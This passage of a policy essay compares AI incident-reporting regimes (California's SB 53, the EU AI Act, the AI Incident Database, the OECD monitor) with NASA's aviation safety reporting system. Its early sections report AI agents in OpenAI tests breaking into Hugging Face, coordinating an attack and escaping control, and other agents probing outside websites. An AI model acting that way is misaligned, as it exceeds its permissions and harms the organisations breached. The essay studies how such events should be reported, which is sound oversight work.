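Keeping reports confidential might make developers more candid, as aviation authorities hope it does for pilots, because a confidential report can't frighten customers or help a competitor. OpenAI published long accounts, let investigators in, and ended up in court, which may persuade other companies to say less. Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that if reporting stays mostly voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't. Requiring every developer to report would remove that disadvantage, whether or not the reports were public.

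An early technical account could also have let criminals copy the attack, because the agents used several weaknesses in software that other companies rely on. OpenAI first told the software's supplier about the weaknesses, gave the public only an outline, and published its technical report five weeks later. Hugging Face announced nothing until it had closed the route the agents had used. The risk of copying is a good reason to delay some details, but not to keep the whole event secret permanently.

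Publication has already been useful to people outside OpenAI. Within days of the attack, Hugging Face publicly advised its users to replace their access credentials. Soon after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered three outside organisations, and the timing suggests that OpenAI's disclosure may well have prompted Anthropic's. Outside experts, including employees of competing companies, publicly asked how secure the test environment had been and how long OpenAI had taken to notice.

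A confidential report under SB 53 would have done none of this. Even if OpenAI had filed one on the first day, Anthropic and Meta would have had to wait for an anonymised summary in 2027, which might not mention impossible test tasks. Arnold and Llerena raise a similar concern about state laws that restrict sharing companies' internal risk assessments, because the federal government is better placed to act on national security threats. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, lets the Commission share confidential information with authorities in other countries if they sign a confidentiality agreement.

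Separating the two purposes would be sensible. A developer could send the state a brief confidential notice as soon as it suspects that a model has escaped, then publish the cause once it has fixed the weaknesses. Arnold and Llerena suggest a similar sequence, with a simple notice first and a fuller report after the event. They would also broaden the reporting criteria to include losing control of a model or having one stolen, even if nobody is harmed. They argue that the criteria can be broad when the report is short, and that an agency should have the power to adjust them as people learn which incidents matter.

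OpenAI now wants SB 53 strengthened too, although it opposed SB 1047, the stricter bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI wants the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another company's security and expose its confidential information. Monitoring would help developers notice more failures, but a separate duty to report would still be needed for anyone else to hear of them.

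Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. The vetoed bill would also have required yearly audits by outside firms. An auditor might have found the gap in OpenAI's monitoring before July, but might equally have trusted the test environment, as OpenAI did.

### Developer records and the five tests

| Record | Fixed trigger | Event-level record | AI identified | Cause described | Exposure known |
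|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 incident reports | Partly, since the developer judges deception and risk | Yes, but not published | Not on the law's list | A short statement to the state | No |
| SB 53 yearly summaries, from 2027 | The same | No | No, anonymised | Unknown | Not required |
| EU serious incident reports | Partly, since the developer judges cause and harm | Not routinely published | To the authority | To the authority | No |
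| OpenAI's accounts of the break-in | No | Yes | Partly, since one model is unnamed | Yes | Partly |
| METR's investigation | No | Yes | Partly | Yes, for the agents' behaviour | Partly |

The public accounts of the Hugging Face break-in explain a failure better than almost any device report or crash narrative, but no law required them. Compulsory records have something like a reporting trigger, but the public can't read them.

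METR's report comes closest to an exposure figure. OpenAI launched "tens of thousands" of agents in these tests. If there were 20,000, about 6% exchanged messages with others and 3.5% joined the attack. The exact number of agents would show how common this behavior was, and a breakdown by model would show whether the newest model behaved worse. The state's figure of more than 80 losses of control can't be converted to a rate, because the public doesn't know how many tests OpenAI ran.

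California's first yearly summary may cover few incidents, or none, if the office decides that events like the Hugging Face break-in don't qualify. Readers of an empty summary couldn't tell whether 2026 was a safe year, the threshold was too high, or developers didn't report what they should have.

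## Databases and schemes that rely on voluntary reports

Many AI failures fall outside all the reporting duties described so far. The main public records of these failures are two collections that draw mostly on the press. In aviation, pilots and mechanics voluntarily report their own mistakes, and some researchers want a similar system for AI.

### Two collections built from the news

McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, recalls starting the AI Incident Database in late 2018 because companies kept repeating one another's mistakes. The nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative now runs it. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and a human editor reviews it. Each event gets one incident number, however many reports cover it. By May 2026 the database held 6,173 reports, according to McGregor's *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026). The incident numbers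 had reached 1,828 by mid-November. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) had counted just over 750 incidents two years earlier.

The AI Incident Database's editors accept reports of both harms and near harms, but they have no fixed definition of AI. They use "adaptive criteria", rules they add to as new kinds of case arrive. This is probably unavoidable with such a varied technology, but changing the rules can change the number of incidents counted.

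McGregor chose the word "incident" partly because "accident" and "failure" leave out harm that someone intended. Many of the database's entries therefore aren't AI failures. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorts the 148 incidents that the database added between May and July 2026 into ten groups. Scams (27), political influence (25) and sexual images (12) make up 43% of the incidents, and in most of these cases the AI did what its user wanted.

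The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is much larger because it is mostly automated, as the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains. A news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day, keeping those in which AI caused harm (incidents) or plausibly could (hazards). Another model writes the title, summary and other details from three of the articles. The OECD doesn't check whether the articles are accurate. It puts the number of new entries at about 10 a day in one passage of the overview and 30 in another.

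By mid-September 2026 the monitor listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards, according to the OECD. One of the newest entries was a warning by China's minister of state security about threats from AI, so an entry doesn't always mean that a particular system failed.

Human editing can make an entry more careful. The AI Incident Database's title for the Minab school strike describes a "Purportedly AI-Enabled Targeting System" that was "Reportedly Implicated". This wording is much closer to what the public knows than the OECD's entry, which presents Maven's role as fact.

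### What the collections miss

According to Mengesha and colleagues, an incident is most likely to enter a public database if it is sudden and dramatic, clearly involves AI, and hurts a vocal English speaker with money and connections. Cases of algorithmic bias that come out through lawsuits are less likely to appear, and governments may suppress incidents related to terrorism.

*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that most entries in the AI Incident Database concerned systems from American companies, and that seven submitters had supplied more than 70% of the incidents. The database therefore depends heavily on what a few people read. *From Incidents to Insights* points out that one keen submitter often adds most of the reports on an incident, so the number of reports is a poor measure of press attention.

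Famous companies also get more than their share of entries. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 incidents with companies' filings to the SEC, warns that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking organisations. OpenAI, which the study left out because it doesn't file with the SEC, had more recorded incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. OpenAI's systems may fail more often than others, but they also have a huge number of users, and the company is often in the news.

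The database's editors try to correct some of these biases. After reports of AI-generated videos around Kosovo's 2026 election, Atherton searched the local news and worked backwards. At least 15 of the 148 new incidents came from Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. This high count probably doesn't mean that Kosovo had unusually serious problems, because many other countries are likely to have similar incidents in their local news that nobody has submitted.

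Gradual harm is harder to record in these databases. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) explains that the AI Incident Database and a similar collection, AIAAIC, define an incident as a single event, so a slow decline in people's critical thinking would rarely qualify. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) found the same problem in 1,331 incidents involving children. A child's gradual dependence on a chatbot seldom leads to an event that anyone reports. The 1,331 accounts came from journalists, litigants, regulators and platforms, and none came from a child.

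Even in medicine, where regulators collect reports, press-based databases record only a small fraction of cases. Of the many problems reported with the TruDi surgical navigation system, the AI Incident Database has entries on the two operations that led to strokes and lawsuits.

The basic fields of an AI Incident Database entry include the date, developer, deployer and people harmed, but not the cause, which appears only if the description mentions it. There seems to be no published figure for how often that happens. Two of the database's entries from November 2026 show that even an open organisation may be able to say little about a failure. In Toyooka, Japan, a self-driving bus swerved to avoid a large oncoming vehicle and hit a stone wall on the first day of a trial. The city promptly published a notice, in which it listed the cause as unknown. In the other case, AI agents run by a testing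 company, Trajectory Labs, tried to exploit weaknesses in the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. Epoch described the events but didn't name the models or their developers, because it hadn't verified which ones were involved.

### Why a rising count is hard to interpret

Incident reports in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and the 2025 total had already passed 2024's by October, according to Booth (2026) in TIME. The increase could mean that AI was failing more often, that people were using it more, or that the press was paying more attention.

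Suppose people use chatbots twice as much as the year before, and the share of failures that reaches the press rises by half. The number of database entries will triple (2 × 1.5) even if the failure rate per conversation stays the same.

The editors' work also affects the count. Atherton reported 109 new incidents for February to April 2026, so the 148 for the next three months were a 36% increase. But some of the new entries concerned events from several years earlier, and others came from deliberate searches like the one in Kosovo.

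The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, although coverage of them seems to be growing. The share could fall without AI becoming safer, for example if the press published more articles about AI companies' share prices. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes and tracks which are gaining or losing coverage. These trends reflect what journalists find interesting, which may be quite different from what is going wrong.

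### The OECD's framework and NIST's plans

Better reporting forms would solve part of the problem. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reviewed the many proposals for incident reporting and found that their designs and aims sometimes conflict. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) lists 29 criteria for describing an incident, which countries can adapt to their own laws.

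The international standards body ISO is turning this list into a standard. The May 2026 draft had 36 items and included near misses, according to Garris's *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*. The final version is planned for October 2027. The standard won't specify who must report an incident, when, or to whom, so an organisation could adopt it in full and never report anything.

The OECD already uses some of the framework's criteria in its monitor, where a language model fills them in from news articles. In September 2025 it was still developing a way for people to submit incidents directly. No organization appears to use the framework yet to collect reports from developers or deployers.

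The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical guidance, held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) describes two planned projects. One will update advice on responding to cyberattacks against AI systems, and the other will produce recommendations on misuse and malfunctions, particularly those that affect national security or public safety. Neither plan mentions collecting data.

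*Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (Ross, 2026), a bill in Congress, would make NIST responsible for a voluntary national database of AI flaws. A flaw wouldn't need to have hurt anyone to be included, so the database could cover problems that the press never hears about. For actual incidents, NIST would only have to bring people together to consider a voluntary process. Unlike the House's defence bill, the text offers no protection to people who report. It doesn't appear to have become law.

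### Pilots who report their own mistakes

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington, DC, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Weeks earlier, another airline's crew had narrowly avoided the same accident, but that airline had warned only its own pilots. AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports* traces the US Aviation Safety Reporting System to the investigation of this crash. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975, but it could also punish pilots, so they had good reason not to report their mistakes to it. NASA began receiving the reports instead in 1976.

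The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) lets pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and anyone else report a hazard or a mistake. NASA's analysts read the report and can call the reporter with questions. They then remove names and other identifying details, and return the part of the form that shows who wrote it to the reporter.

The reporter gets limited protection in return. As the law firm Shackelford's *FAA Updates Aviation Safety Reporting Program* explains, the FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it waives the penalty. The waiver applies only if the pilot broke the rule inadvertently and files the report within 10 days, and it doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The FAA also promises not to use the report itself for disciplinary action.

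NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began with about 400 reports a month and received 106,087 in 2023, according to the *ASRS Program Briefing*, which puts the total at more than two million. NASA can send an alert when a report reveals a fixable hazard, and it had sent over 6,200 by mid-2016, about one for every 220 reports (NASA, 2016). It also publishes a selection of anonymous reports in a searchable database and a monthly newsletter. NASA can't order a repair, and nobody knows how many accidents the alerts have prevented. But a pilot who misreads a confusing chart now has a way to warn pilots at other airlines, which pilots lacked in 1974.

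Even with two million reports, NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) can't show how often things go wrong in the air. Reports fell 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, which NASA (2021) attributes to the reduction in flights during the pandemic. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* says that when reports rose again in 2023, NASA called it a sign of a "healthy safety culture". Both explanations are plausible, and neither is about how safely people were flying. Dividing by the number of flights wouldn't give a reliable rate either, because a pilot who fears a penalty has more reason to report than one who only noticed a hazard.

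US law requires aircraft operators to report accidents, so the rate of aircraft crashes can be calculated without voluntary reports, which describe mistakes that might lead to a crash. For AI, reporting is compulsory in only a few areas, such as self-driving car crashes.

| Record | Fixed trigger | Event-level record | AI identified | Cause described | Exposure known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | No, the rules change and submitters choose | Yes | Usually | If the source gives it | No |
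| OECD monitor | A written definition, but only for events in the news | Yes, with some duplicates | Usually | If the articles give it | No |
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | No, reporters choose | Yes, for a published selection | Does not apply | Yes, in the reporter's words | Not in the reports |

### Whether the aviation scheme would suit AI

NASA has stated in official paperwork that the aviation system takes reports from individuals, not businesses. The nearest equivalent for AI would take reports from nurses, detectives, welfare caseworkers and software engineers. A radiologist could report a tumour that both doctor and software had missed, without waiting for the hospital to decide whether the harm was serious enough to report. Such reports would cover much more than press-based databases, which depend on someone taking an interest in a failure, as reporters did with New York's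 MyCity chatbot.

The FAA can suspend a pilot's licence, so it can offer to waive that penalty in return for a report. It is less obvious what penalty anyone could waive for AI engineers, who need no licence to build a system and are more likely to fear being fired or sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement. California's SB 53 protects some developers' employees who report catastrophic risks, but most AI failures are far less serious. Cities could offer protection more easily. San José, for example, can dismiss staff for breaking its AI policy, so it could promise not to discipline anyone who promptly reports an honest mistake.

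The reports would also need to go to an organisation that reporters trust. *Beyond Training* (2026) draws on aviation to argue that operators, regulators and investigators should be separate bodies, because otherwise operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them. NASA was a good recipient for pilots' reports because it understood aircraft and had no power over pilots' licences. NIST also has technical staff and doesn't license or fine AI companies. The House bill would let a university run its database of flaws. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, was developing a confidential AI incident repository in 2025, according to *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*.

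An organization that holds AI failure reports would find it harder to keep them anonymous than NASA does, because so few companies train the most powerful models. This is much less of a problem for reports from hospitals and police forces, because so many of these organizations use similar software.

Companies may gain little from such a scheme, even if their reports stay anonymous. They usually worry more about lawsuits and lost customers than about a regulator's fine, and the aviation waiver protects them from neither. McGregor points out that injured people's lawyers can demand a company's written records of harm, so the companies that understand AI failures best have a strong reason not to document them. Congress could ban the use of incident reports in lawsuits, as it did for reports filed under CIRCIA. But extending the ban to a company's internal records could leave an injured person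 unable to prove what happened.

McGregor advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing liability. This could make that company's products safer, but other developers would learn nothing, much as happens when lawyers keep a data breach investigation privileged. McGregor gives governments more promising advice, which is to start with security incidents because companies already work together on these. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes this kind of continuing exchange among developers, researchers and governments as separate from formal reports to an authority.

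The aviation system never depended on persuading airlines to confess, which is a good reply to the objection about companies. It protects individuals who report, while other rules compel airlines to do so. *Beyond Predictable Paths* suggests that reporting under the EU's AI Act could combine protection and compulsion, as European aviation does. Some companies also cooperate when it takes little effort. NASA says that companies that already collect safety reports from their staff can forward them electronically.

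This reply is convincing for hospitals, cities and police forces, where thousands of people see the same few products fail and could report without being identified. It is weaker for developers of the most powerful models, where few people know about any given failure and the employer controls the logs needed to explain it. A voluntary scheme might still add useful detail about those companies, but probably only after a law had made them report the failure itself.
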